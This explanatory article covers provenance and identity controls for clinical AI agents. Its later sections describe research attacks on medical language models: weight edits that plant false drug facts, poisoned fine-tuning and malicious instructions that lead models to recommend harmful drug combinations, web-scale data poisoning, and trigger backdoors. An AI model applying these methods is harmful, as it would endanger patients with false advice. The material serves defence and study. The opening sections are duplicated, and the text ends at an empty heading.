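# Identity and provenance controls for models, agents, tools and data sources in clinical AI systems

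## What are identity and provenance controls, and what parts of a clinical AI system do they cover?

A clinical AI system is software that uses a trained model to help care for patients, for instance by summarising a record or drafting a prescription. A hospital usually assembles one from parts that different people made. One company trains the model, another writes the program around it, a third sells the drug data, and the hospital's own staff write the records that the model reads. Identity controls give each of these parts, and each person or program that acts in the system, a name that others can check. Provenance controls record where each part came from, what its makers built it from and what anyone did to it afterwards.

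Identity and provenance controls were first developed for ordinary software, where attackers have long tried to insert malicious code into programs on their way from author to user. AI adds a difficulty, which Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, trace to the nature of trained parts. An engineer can read a script or a settings file and work out what it will do, but nobody can do that with a model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A hospital therefore has to rely on testing the model and knowing where it came from.

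### A discharge-medication assistant

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI assistant for discharge medication. When a doctor marks a patient as ready to go home, the assistant reads the patient's record, works out which drugs the patient takes, checks them against each other and against the hospital's guidelines, and drafts a medication list. A pharmacist corrects the draft and approves it.

The assistant runs on an open-weight language model, meaning that the developer has published the weights for anyone to download. Its eight billion weights fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the hospital runs a quantized copy, which stores each weight in about 4 bits and takes roughly a quarter of the space. The model runs inside an agent, which is software that lets the model choose and carry out actions. The agent can call two tools, which are programs that do a job on request. One checks drugs for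 interactions, and the other is the record system's FHIR interface, through which the agent reads the record and files its draft. FHIR is a standard from the health-data body HL7 for representing and exchanging health records. The assistant gets its information from two data sources, the patient's record and a store of guidelines.

| Part | Who makes it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model, original weights | An AI developer | Once or twice a year |
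| Model, quantized copy | A volunteer on a public model-sharing site | Whenever someone repeats the conversion |
| Agent | A software vendor; the hospital's IT staff edit its instructions | Every few weeks |
| Drug-interaction checker | A drug-information company | Program yearly, drug data weekly |
| FHIR interface | The vendor of the record system | A few upgrades a year |
| Patient's record | Doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratories | Many times a day during a stay |
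| Guideline store | Medical societies write the guidelines; the hospital loads and indexes them | Monthly |

The intervals are invented, but the components of real systems change just as unevenly. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a team can refresh the documents that a system searches without touching the model, and an outside data supplier can change content or format without issuing a new version number. The quantized copy has its own row because quantization produces a different file with different numerical behaviour, and that file often keeps the original's name.

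Each row also includes a good deal of underlying software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects, enough to build and run an AI system from end to end, and counted 11,508 further packages that those projects depend on, directly or indirectly. Together they contain about 392 million lines of code. The set covers training as well as use, so the hospital's share would be smaller.

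A hospital can examine the model file if it has the open weights, but not if it rents a model over the internet. The provider of a rented model can also replace it without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an older test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers could not return to the earlier version.

Agents of this kind exist mostly in research so far. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 223 studies in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* and found the work concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings, though their search ended in October 2025. MIRA, the physician agent in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, is fairly similar to the invented assistant. It requests laboratory values or scans by filling in FHIR fields, and a sealed-off test server returns data based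 on the records of real past patients.

### Hashes, keys, signatures, certificates, attestations and logs

Most controls for these parts combine a few cryptographic techniques. The simplest is the hash, a short, fixed-length value computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits whether the file holds one guideline or a whole model. According to NIST, the US standards institute, any change to a file will very probably change its hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. The hospital computes the hash of the quantized model when its safety committee approves the file, and again each time the server loads it. If the values match, the file has not changed since approval, though it may already have been bad then.

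Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash does not show who created a file. To show that, the author needs a key pair, which is two mathematically linked values. The author keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. For example, the company that makes the interaction checker keeps its private key at its own offices, and every hospital that buys the checker has the public key.

With those keys the company can make a digital signature. In most of the schemes that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves, the signer first hashes the file and then works on the hash:

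- signature = Sign(private key, hash of file)
- Verify(public key, hash of file, signature) = valid or invalid

The company signs its weekly drug data, and the hospital's server verifies the signature before loading the data. According to NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature assures the hospital that the claimed signer signed the file and that nobody has modified it since. The 2023 signature schemes would probably not withstand a large quantum computer. In August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two newer schemes designed to withstand one, which matters for any record that a hospital will want to verify decades from now.

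A valid signature does not by itself prove who signed a file. Anyone can generate a key pair and sign a file under someone else's name, and in NIST's example they pose as the President of the United States. The signature will still verify, so the hospital needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the person named. A certificate provides that reason. A trusted body, the certification authority, obtains proof of the owner's identity and then signs a statement that links the owner's name to the public key. When an upgrade to the FHIR interface arrives, the hospital takes the vendor's public key from such a certificate, not from the email that came with the upgrade.

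An attestation is a signed claim about something. In the widely used in-toto format, the statement contains its subject's hash, the type of claim, and the claim itself. For example, the volunteer who quantized the model could attest that a named conversion program, set to 4 bits, produced the file with this hash from the original weights with that hash. Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows that a known signer issued exactly this statement, but not that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact.

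A transparency log is a public record of signatures that anyone can inspect and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs one. When the agent's vendor signs a new release with Sigstore, the signing program creates a new key pair, a developer logs in to an ordinary account, and Sigstore's certification authority issues a certificate that links the public key to that account. The certificate lasts ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page. The program signs the release, deletes the private key, and enters the hash, signature and certificate in the log. If a hospital installs the release a month later, the certificate will have expired, but the log's timestamp shows that the release was signed while the certificate was valid.

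The log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes of hashes whose top value depends on every entry, and its operator signs that value at intervals. Altering an old entry would change the top value, which would reveal the alteration to anyone who checked. The vendor can also search the log for its own name and find a signature on a release it never made. Sigstore's *Security model*, a page last updated in 2022, states that the project does not guarantee that anyone will notice misbehaviour in logs that no outsider monitors. A thief who takes over a developer's account can also obtain a genuine certificate, and the log only makes the theft discoverable.

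### Four questions about any part

The hospital can ask four questions about each row of the table and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

- Is it unaltered? A matching hash settles this, back to the moment when someone took the first hash.
- Who made it? A signature settles this if a certificate, or some other trusted route, ties the key to a name.
- How did they make it? An attestation gives an answer, which is worth as much as the person or machine that signed it.
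- Is it fit for use? Only a test on the task itself can show this.

Whether a hospital can check how a part was made depends largely on whether someone else can repeat the work. Cesarano and Monperrus count quantization among the deterministic steps, meaning that the same input and settings give the same output, so the hospital could run the conversion again and compare hashes. It can't check training this way, because two runs of the same recipe on the same machines produce different weights, so a mismatch proves nothing. For the original weights, the hospital has to trust the developer or whoever observed the training. Even an attestation system that worked correctly would issue valid attestations for a model that an intruder had corrupted inside the developer's own cluster. A dedicated format for signing models covers all of a model's files at once, but it does not remove this reliance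 on trust.

Suppose the hospital had instead chosen a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model. The hash matches, the signature belongs to a converter the hospital knows, and the attestation correctly describes the conversion. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, tested a 4-bit copy of this model on nearly the same task as the assistant's. The model had to list every drug marked as active in the FHIR data of 200 synthetic patients. It found 96% of the drugs for patients with one active drug. For patients with eleven, it found 24%, or two or three drugs, even though nobody had tampered with anything.

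The exact figure is uncertain because the median patient in the study took five drugs, so the result for eleven probably rests on few people, and because Pator counted a drug as missed if the model changed even the formatting of its name. Still, formatting is unlikely to explain all of such a steep fall, especially since the larger Llama-3.3-70B stayed close to perfect up to sixteen drugs under the same strict marking. Llama was also in 4-bit form, so 4-bit storage alone does not explain Mistral's failure.

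Pator also varied how the program wrote the record into the model's input. Mistral-7B scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented drugs and has a maximum of 1, when given raw FHIR data. It scored 0.91 when given the same information as plain English sentences, with active drugs first. The model file and its hash were the same both times. Fitness therefore depends on both the model and the agent that prepares its input, so certifying the model alone cannot establish it. Knowing that a model has had medical training doesn't help much either. BioMistral-7B, which its makers had trained further on medical papers, returned nothing usable for any of the 200 patients.

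Quantization itself reduces accuracy more in some models than in others. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) compared five models with seven or eight billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, scores on multiple-choice medical tests barely changed. At 4 bits, the paper's headline loss is a 19.7% fall for BioMistral-7B on one exam, but I would not conclude much from it, because the score fell from 21.3% to 17.1% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. The result for Med42-8B, a medical model, is more informative. Its score fell from 61.0% to 56.9% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, while Qwen2.5-7B lost less than a point.

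## What are identity and provenance controls, and what parts of a clinical AI system do they cover?

A clinical AI system is software that uses a trained model to help care for patients, for instance by summarising a record or drafting a prescription. A hospital usually assembles one from parts made by different people. One company trains the model, another writes the program around it, a third sells the drug data, and the hospital's own staff write the records that the model reads. Identity controls bind each of these parts, and each person or program that acts in the system, to a name that others can check. Provenance controls record where each part came from, what its makers built it from and what anyone did to it afterwards.

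Identity and provenance controls developed in ordinary software, where attackers have long tried to slip malicious code into a program on its way from author to user. AI adds a difficulty, which *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces to trained parts. An engineer can read a script or a settings file and work out what it will do, but nobody can do that with a model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A hospital therefore has to rely on testing the model and on knowing where it came from.

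### A discharge-medication assistant

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI assistant for discharge medication. When a doctor marks a patient as ready to go home, the assistant reads the patient's record to work out which drugs they take, checks the drugs against each other and the hospital's guidelines, and drafts a medication list. A pharmacist then corrects and approves the draft.

The assistant runs on an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The model's eight billion weights fill 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the hospital runs a quantized copy, which stores each weight in about 4 bits and takes roughly a quarter of the space. The model is part of an agent, software in which the model chooses and carries out actions. The agent can call two tools, programs that do a job on request. One checks drugs for interactions. The other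 is the record system's FHIR interface, through which the agent reads the record and files its draft. FHIR is the health-data body HL7's standard for representing and exchanging health records. The information comes from two data sources, the patient's record and a store of guidelines.

| Part | Who makes it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model, original weights | An AI developer | Once or twice a year |
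| Model, quantized copy | A volunteer on a public model-sharing site | Whenever someone repeats the conversion |
| Agent | A software vendor; the hospital's IT staff edit its instructions | Every few weeks |
| Drug-interaction checker | A drug-information company | Program yearly, drug data weekly |
| FHIR interface | The vendor of the record system | A few upgrades a year |
| Patient's record | Doctors, nurses, pharmacists, laboratories | Many times a day during a stay |
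| Guideline store | Medical societies write the guidelines; the hospital loads and indexes them | Monthly |

The intervals are invented, but the parts of real systems also change at uneven intervals. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a team can update the documents a system searches without changing the model, and that an outside data supplier can alter content or format without issuing a new version number. The quantized copy has its own row because conversion produces a different file, with different numerical behaviour, that often keeps the original's name.

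Each row also covers a lot of underlying software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects, enough to build and run an AI system from end to end. Those projects depend, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages, and the total is about 392 million lines of code. The set covers training as well as use, so the hospital's share would be smaller.

A hospital that uses an open-weight model at least has the file and can examine it, which it can't do with a model it rents over the internet. The provider of a rented model can also replace it without changing its name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an older test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and customers could not return to the earlier version.

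Agents of this kind exist mostly in research so far. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 223 studies and found the work concentrated in benchmarks and controlled settings, though its search ended in October 2025. MIRA, the physician agent in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, is a fairly close parallel to the invented assistant. It requests laboratory values or scans by filling in FHIR fields, and an isolated test server returns data based on real patients' records.

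### Hashes, keys, signatures, certificates, attestations and logs

Most controls for these parts combine a few cryptographic techniques. The simplest is the hash, a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits whether the file holds one guideline or a whole model. According to NIST, the US standards institute, any change to a file will very probably change its hash, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. The hospital computes the hash of the quantized model when its safety committee approves the file, and again each time the server loads it. If the values match, the file has not changed since approval, but a file that was already bad when the committee approved it will also match.

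Anyone can compute a file's hash, so a hash does not tie the file to its author. To do that, the author needs a key pair, which is two mathematically linked values. The author keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. For example, the company that makes the interaction checker keeps its private key secure at its own offices, and every hospital that buys the checker has the public key.

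With those keys the company can make a digital signature. In most of the schemes that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves, the signer first hashes the file and then works on the hash:

- signature = Sign(private key, hash of file)
- Verify(public key, hash of file, signature) = valid or invalid

The company signs its weekly drug data, and the hospital's server verifies the signature before loading the data. According to NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature assures the hospital that the claimed signer signed the file and that nobody has modified it since. NIST does not expect the 2023 signature schemes to withstand a large quantum computer. In August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two newer schemes designed to withstand one, which matters for any record that a hospital will want to verify decades from now.

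A valid signature alone does not prove that the signer is who they claim to be. In NIST's example, anyone can generate a key pair, sign a file with it and pose as the President of the United States, and the signature will still verify. The hospital also needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the person named, and a certificate provides it. A trusted body, called the certification authority, obtains proof of the owner's identity and then signs a statement that links the owner's name to the public key. When an upgrade to the FHIR interface arrives, the hospital takes the vendor's public key from such a certificate, not from the email that came with the upgrade.

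An attestation is a signed statement about a file or a running system. In the widely used in-toto format, the statement contains its subject's hash, the type of claim, and the claim itself. The volunteer who quantized the model could attest that the file with this hash came from the original weights with that hash, using a named conversion program set to 4 bits. Kainan and Hershman (2026) explain in *Agentic process evidence* that a valid signature shows that a known signer issued exactly this statement, but not that the statement is true or includes every relevant fact.

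A transparency log is a public, searchable record of signatures from which nobody can remove an entry without being noticed. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs one. When the agent's vendor signs a new release with Sigstore, the signing program creates a new key pair, a developer logs in to an ordinary account, and Sigstore's certification authority issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page, the certificate is valid for ten minutes. The program signs the release, discards the private key, and enters the hash, signature and certificate in the log. A hospital that installs the release a month later finds an expired certificate, but the log's timestamp shows that the release was signed while the certificate was valid.

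The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes of hashes in which the top value depends on every entry below it. The log service signs that top value at intervals, so altering an old entry would change the value and reveal the alteration. The vendor can also search the log for its own name and find a signature on a release it never made. But Sigstore's *Security model*, last updated in 2022, warns that misbehaviour may go undetected if no outsider monitors the logs. A thief who takes over a developer's account can also obtain a genuine certificate, and the log only makes the theft discoverable.

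### Four questions about any part

The hospital can ask four questions about each row of the table, and people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

- Is it unaltered? A matching hash settles this, back to the moment when someone took the first hash.
- Who made it? A signature settles this if a certificate, or some other trusted route, ties the key to a name.
- How did they make it? An attestation gives an answer, which is worth as much as the person or machine that signed it.
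- Is it fit for use? Only a test on the task itself can show this.

How well a hospital can verify how a component was made depends on whether the process can be repeated. Cesarano and Monperrus count quantization among the deterministic steps, meaning the same input and settings give the same output, so the hospital could run the conversion again and compare hashes. Two training runs with the same recipe on the same machines produce different weights, so a mismatch there would not show tampering. The hospital therefore has to trust the developer's account of how the original weights were made, and an intruder who corrupted a model inside the developer's cluster would get valid attestations for it. A dedicated model-signing format covers all of a model's files at once, but the hospital still has to trust the developer's account.

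Suppose the hospital had instead chosen Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model, in 4-bit form, and that the hash matched, the signature belonged to a converter the hospital knew, and the attestation correctly described the conversion. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (Pator, 2026) tested a 4-bit copy of this model on a task close to the assistant's. The model had to list every drug marked as active in the FHIR data of each of 200 synthetic patients. Average recall (the share of active drugs that the model listed) was 96% for patients with one active drug. For patients with eleven, it was 24%, or two or three drugs, even though nobody had tampered with anything.

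The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. The median patient in the study took five drugs, so the result for eleven drugs probably comes from few patients, and Pator counted a drug as missed even if the model only changed the formatting of its name. But the same strict marking applied to patients taking one drug, and to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which stayed close to perfect up to sixteen drugs. Llama also ran in 4-bit form, so 4-bit storage alone does not explain Mistral's failure.

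Pator also varied how the program wrote the record into the model's input. Mistral-7B scored 0.72 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and invented drugs and has a maximum of 1, when given raw FHIR data. It scored 0.91 when given the drug history as plain English sentences, with active drugs first. The model file was the same both times. Fitness for use therefore depends on both the model and the agent that feeds it, so a certificate for the model alone could not establish it. Medical training does not guarantee fitness either. BioMistral-7B, a model further trained on medical papers, returned nothing usable for any of the 200 patients.

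The loss of accuracy from quantization varies from model to model. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, compared five models of seven or eight billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 8 bits, scores on multiple-choice medical tests barely changed. At 4 bits, the paper highlights a 19.7% fall for BioMistral-7B on one exam, but this is weak evidence because the score fell from 21.3% to 17.1% on four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%. Med42-8B, another medical model, provides stronger evidence, falling from 61.0% to 56.9% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, while Qwen2.5-7B lost less than a point.

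Other tests also show that a good result for a model's original weights may not hold for the quantized copy a hospital runs. *Medmarks* (2026) compared the official weights of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with copies that volunteers had quantized, and reports a small but consistent drop in performance at 4 bits. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), some quantized models kept their accuracy and others lost a great deal of it, so the paper advises hospitals to validate each quantized configuration before clinical use.

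Data sources can fail in the same way. A patient's record may be unaltered, come from the right clinic and carry a full history of edits, yet still list a drug the patient no longer takes. *Framework for Improving Patient Safety* cites studies in which more than 80% of medication lists contained errors.

### Who is asking, and what it may do

Identity controls apply to requests as well as to files. When the agent asks the FHIR interface for a patient's prescriptions, the interface must first establish which program is calling (authentication), which it does by checking the credential the agent presents. It must then decide whether this agent may read this patient's prescriptions, file a draft or place an order (authorization). If the agent tries to place an order, the interface should refuse even though the agent is genuine, because the hospital meant it only to draft.

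Mistakes in authorization don't show up as authentication failures. If an administrator gives the agent a senior doctor's rights, the interface will correctly identify the agent and then let it cancel a prescription.

With signed files, the hospital must likewise establish both who signed the file and whether it accepts software from that signer. A Sigstore check compares the identity in the certificate with an expected identity, which the hospital has to supply. A stranger can validly sign a new version of the agent, so the hospital relies on its own list of accepted signers to keep that version off the server.

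### The history of a part and the history of an answer

A complete history of every part of the system does not explain how a particular medication list came about. The model's history, for example, is the same for every patient. The history of one patient's list includes the state of the record when the assistant drafted the list, the guideline passages the agent retrieved, the interaction checker's reply and the pharmacist's changes.

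An inventory lists a system's components but does not record the process behind a given result. Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, make this point about programs that AI agents write, where a bill of materials can name the model but does not record how the agent produced the program. They propose a signed record that links an agent's sessions to their outcome, but they describe a design and report no trial of it.

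This gap makes gradual failures hard to trace. Suppose that within two weeks the hospital re-indexes its guideline store, the vendor tightens a filter on the agent's output, and someone in IT edits the agent's instructions. The draft lists get worse, but no error message appears, and any of the three changes could be the cause. Cesarano and Monperrus, who use a very similar case, want serving software to label every response with the versions of the model, instructions, document index, filters and settings that produced it. They write that mainstream software does not yet do this.

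Such labels are useful only if the hospital has also kept the history of the parts. A hash in the log of a patient's list identifies the exact model file, but the hospital needs the file's own record to find out who converted it and from what. That record does not show which patients' lists the file helped produce.

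## What can go wrong for patients when a component is altered or its origin is unknown?

A corrupted model can recommend dangerous drugs and still pass the tests that developers usually publish. Researchers have shown this for medical language models by corrupting the original training data, the data for fine-tuning (a shorter round of training that adapts a trained model to a new task), or the finished model file. The hospital needs to know where the corruption entered because that determines which control can help. A hash or signature can reveal a change to the finished file, but if the developer unknowingly trained the model on false text, the developer's signature will still be valid.

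### Editing a finished model

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues planted false medical claims in four open-weight models of six to eight billion parameters by changing about 1.1% of their weights. One claim was that insulin, which lowers blood sugar, treats low blood sugar.

The team tested 1,025 such facts. After the edit, the models became less likely to complete a sentence with the right answer and much more likely to complete it with the planted one, even when the researchers reworded the question. The false facts also affected related answers. For example, after an edit planted the claim that nitroprusside, a drug for high blood pressure, treats high blood sugar, the model's answers repeated the claim when the team asked about the drug in other contexts. GPT-4o wrote the test items, and a doctor who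 checked 50 of them found 47 fully consistent with the intended false fact.

In a further test, the team planted false statements in Llama-3 8B related to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The edited model answered 36% of the questions differently from the original. Some of the changed answers could be correct, since the original model also makes mistakes, so the 36% is not an error rate.

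Han and colleagues then looked for side effects that might expose the attack. They found no change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. This isn't surprising, because a false claim about one drug hardly affects the prediction of general text. An exam would reveal the edit only if it included a question about that drug.

To detect such edits, Han and colleagues propose comparing the hash of a downloaded model with that of the original on the developer's official page, though they note that this has not been extensively validated in practice. The discharge-medication assistant uses a quantized copy, whose hash would differ from the original's even without tampering. The hospital would therefore have to repeat the conversion from weights it had checked against the developer's hash. If it instead used the hash of the volunteer's file as its reference, it would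 miss anything the volunteer had changed.

Han and colleagues also warn that models fine-tuned from an edited model can inherit its false facts. A fine-tuned model's hash will not match the original's either, so the hospital needs a record of which model it was derived from.

### Fine-tuning on harmful answers

An early clinical experiment on poisoned fine-tuning used BioGPT, a biomedical model based on GPT-2's design. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) adapted BioGPT to breast cancer with 65,000 de-identified notes from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. They then corrupted some versions by training them further on poisoned answers and others by editing their weights. To test the models, they wrote 44 questions about treatment and side effects and used synonyms to expand these to 1,936 pairs of questions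 and answers.

One poisoned version of the model recommended mesna for diarrhoea, with a fluent but false explanation of how it works. Mesna protects the bladder during chemotherapy, and the correct answer was loperamide. Das and colleagues conclude that standard metrics can hardly distinguish poisoned answers from clean ones, but their results only partly support this. On a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, the clean fine-tuned model scored 1.00, the version with poisoned training 0.73 and the edited version 0.31. They report no clinician ratings, so it's unclear whether an oncologist would have been fooled.

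In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on newer models. They fine-tuned each model on either normal or harmful answers about real patients' notes, then asked it to advise on other notes. They also added malicious instructions to the input of models that had not been fine-tuned. The table gives the share of cases in which a model recommended a harmful combination of drugs.

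| Model | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers | Malicious instructions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 60.2% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4 | 1.0% | 77.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 5.5% | 94.5% | 86.0% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.5% | 91.0% | 96.5% |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 1.5% | 74.1% | 11.4% |

The poisoned models also gave other kinds of bad advice. GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases after clean fine-tuning but in 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning, which also led it to order far more scans. PMC-Llama, a specialised medical model, resisted the malicious instructions mainly because it was poor at following any instructions.

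GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 both date from 2024, so these results can't establish how 2026 models would behave. But Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the older Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4, so progress up to that point had not made the models more robust.

Yang and colleagues report that the poisoned versions of GPT-4o performed about as well as the clean ones on medical benchmarks. On one set of exam questions, the version trained to recommend harmful drug combinations scored 80.2%, against 80.8% for its clean counterpart. The gap was larger on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, where the same poisoned version scored 61.2% against 67.7%, a difference of about three standard errors. A hospital would probably not notice this gap, because it would have only one of the two models. Nor is a score of 61.2% suspicious in itself, since a clean version fine-tuned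 for a different task scored 61.6%.

A signature would not reveal this kind of poisoning if the person who did the fine-tuning also signed the result. A record of the fine-tuning data would help more, because someone could read the examples and find out who supplied them. Yang and colleagues also found that the weights added to Llama-3.3 by poisoned fine-tuning had larger values. This difference might become a way to detect poisoning, but only where the hospital has the weights and knows what normal ones look like.

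The assistant's drug-interaction checker is another defence, since it is a separate program that does not depend on the model's training. It could stop many of the harmful combinations, but only if the agent sends it the final drug list. It would not detect a missing vaccine or an unnecessary scan.

In most of the models, malicious instructions did about as much damage as poisoned fine-tuning (last column of the table). They did so without changing the weights, so the model's hash stayed the same. The hospital should therefore hash and sign the agent's instructions as it does the model, and record who changed them.

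### False articles in the original training data

An attacker may not need access to the model or the hospital's systems, because developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, where anyone can publish. Alber and colleagues tested this risk in medicine in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a short notice from a US patient-safety agency, describes the test as a simulated attack.

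The researchers worked with The Pile, a widely used public training dataset. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001% of the text, with about 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation. This increased harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that recounts the same experiment, adds that the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

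An increase of 4.8% is small compared with the effects that Yang and colleagues obtained, but the attack required far less access. An attacker can plant false articles on the web without access to any developer or hospital, and a single public dataset can be used to train many models.

No integrity check at the hospital would detect this, since the model came from its stated developer and nobody altered it after release. If investigators later found the false articles, provenance records of each model's training data would show which other models were trained on them.

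Alber and colleagues also tried a defence that requires no knowledge of how a model was trained. They screened the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. According to the review, the screen had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 81.3%, so it caught about eleven in twelve harmful answers, and nearly one in five of its alarms was false. Hospitals can also use this kind of check on models they rent.

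### How many false examples does an attack need?

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that an attacker needs only 100 to 500 poisoned examples to compromise a model, however large the training set is. They base this on 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025, in which attacks typically succeeded at least 60% of the time. If they are right, a hospital network can't protect a model simply by pooling more data. In their example, 250 poisoned images would be 0.025% of a set of a million, too few for ordinary statistical checks to detect.

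Yang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the attack requires a substantial number of poisoned examples. In their experiments, harmful advice became more common as the share of poisoned examples rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned.

The two papers may disagree because they measure different things. Abtahi and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model misbehaves on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a particular phrase or mark. Yang and colleagues count harmful advice across patients' notes in general. A model could plausibly learn to respond to one rare trigger from a few hundred examples but need many more to change its advice for most patients.

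The trigger experiments also tend to involve much simpler behaviour than medical advice. Anthropic, an AI developer, describes experiments in which poisoned documents taught models to produce random text after a certain phrase, which a doctor would notice at once. Many of the imaging results that Abtahi and colleagues rely on come from standard laboratory image sets, and only some come from medical ones. The figure of 100 to 500 is therefore better evidence that large datasets offer little protection against triggers than it is that 250 records could corrupt a prescribing assistant.

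### Scenarios that nobody has observed

Abtahi and colleagues apply these findings to eight scenarios in health care, which they call "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". In one, an insider adds 250 to 300 images to the data for a pneumonia detector, which then misses the disease in certain groups of patients. In another, someone corrupts a commercial model at its vendor, and 50 to 200 institutions adopt it. They rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three, because a high rating would require direct support from studies relevant to health care.

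In the scenario that tests provenance most severely, an organised group sends several hundred people to real appointments to give false medical histories. An AI scribe, a program that writes up conversations between patients and doctors, accurately records what they say, and the hospital later trains other models on its records. Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent for it.

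The thought experiment is still useful because every control would work as designed. The visits took place, a genuine clinician saw each patient, and nobody altered the notes. The hospital would have to notice a pattern across many patients, which privacy law makes harder, though the authors think hospitals could overcome the obstacles. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* similarly distinguishes between checking whether AI generated an online health text and checking whether its medical claim is accurate.

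Abtahi and colleagues also match each of the eight scenarios with defences. Provenance is the main defence in only two, the vendor attack and the manipulation of historical data on organ transplants. For several others, they propose running different models side by side and having clinicians examine cases where the answers differ, but they have not tested this. One version compares the current model with its predecessors, so the hospital would need to have kept the old files and know exactly which is which.

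Experts also estimate that attacks would commonly go undetected for 6 to 12 months, and sometimes for years, but no hospital has measured these delays.

### Failures without an attacker

Components can also harm patients when everyone is honest. Suppose a disk fails in the hypothetical hospital, and the IT staff restore the assistant from a backup that contains last spring's model. The safety committee approved that model, the developer's signature on it is still valid, and the file's hash matches the old approval record. But the committee has since replaced the model because it tended to leave out inhalers. A server that accepts any properly signed model will load it. To prevent this, the server has to compare the file with the currently approved version, and somebody has to remove old versions from the approved list.

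If a drug-interaction checker's weekly update fails without an alert, the checker will keep using a correctly signed file from last month, which lacks the latest warnings. The signature remains valid even when the information is outdated, so the hospital also needs to check the file's date.

A hospital can also run the right version of a model on the wrong patients. The copy of Mistral-7B that Pator tested did well only for patients who took few drugs. A hospital that approved such a model after testing it on a surgical ward, where many patients are young and take few drugs, could seriously harm patients by using the same model, with the same hash, on a geriatric ward.

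To prevent this, the hospital could record which patients a model was tested on and have the agent check each new patient against that record. For instance, the agent could decline to draft a list for a child if the committee had approved the assistant only for adults. Because the record alone would not stop anyone, it has to be connected to the authorization rules that decide when the agent may run.

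An approved component can harm patients even when it is unaltered and its origin is known. For decades, US laboratories estimated kidney function with a formula that included the patient's race. Abtahi and colleagues write that these calculations systematically delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation until their removal in 2022. Any hospital could have confirmed that its software applied the formula exactly as published, but this would not have shortened the delay. Knowing which formula produced which result does help a hospital find the affected patients and recalculate their results.

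### How much harm has reached patients?

The kidney formula is a documented case of harm with no attacker involved. The evidence on tampered and poisoned models comes from experiments in which Han, Das, Yang and their colleagues had models answer test questions or advise on stored notes. Nobody treated a patient based on the answers, so the results show what a corrupted model writes but not how often a doctor or pharmacist would act on it. In January 2026, Abtahi and colleagues still described poisoning as a theoretical vulnerability that might one day lead to documented clinical disasters.

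The lack of known attacks is only weak reassurance. Attacks could be rare, or hospitals could be attributing them to ordinary error. Language models make mistakes without any interference, so a hospital that sees a wrong dose in a draft has little reason to suspect an attack. Even if someone does become suspicious, the hospital may be unable to investigate if it has not kept the model file and a record of where the file came from.

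### Which control would detect which failure?

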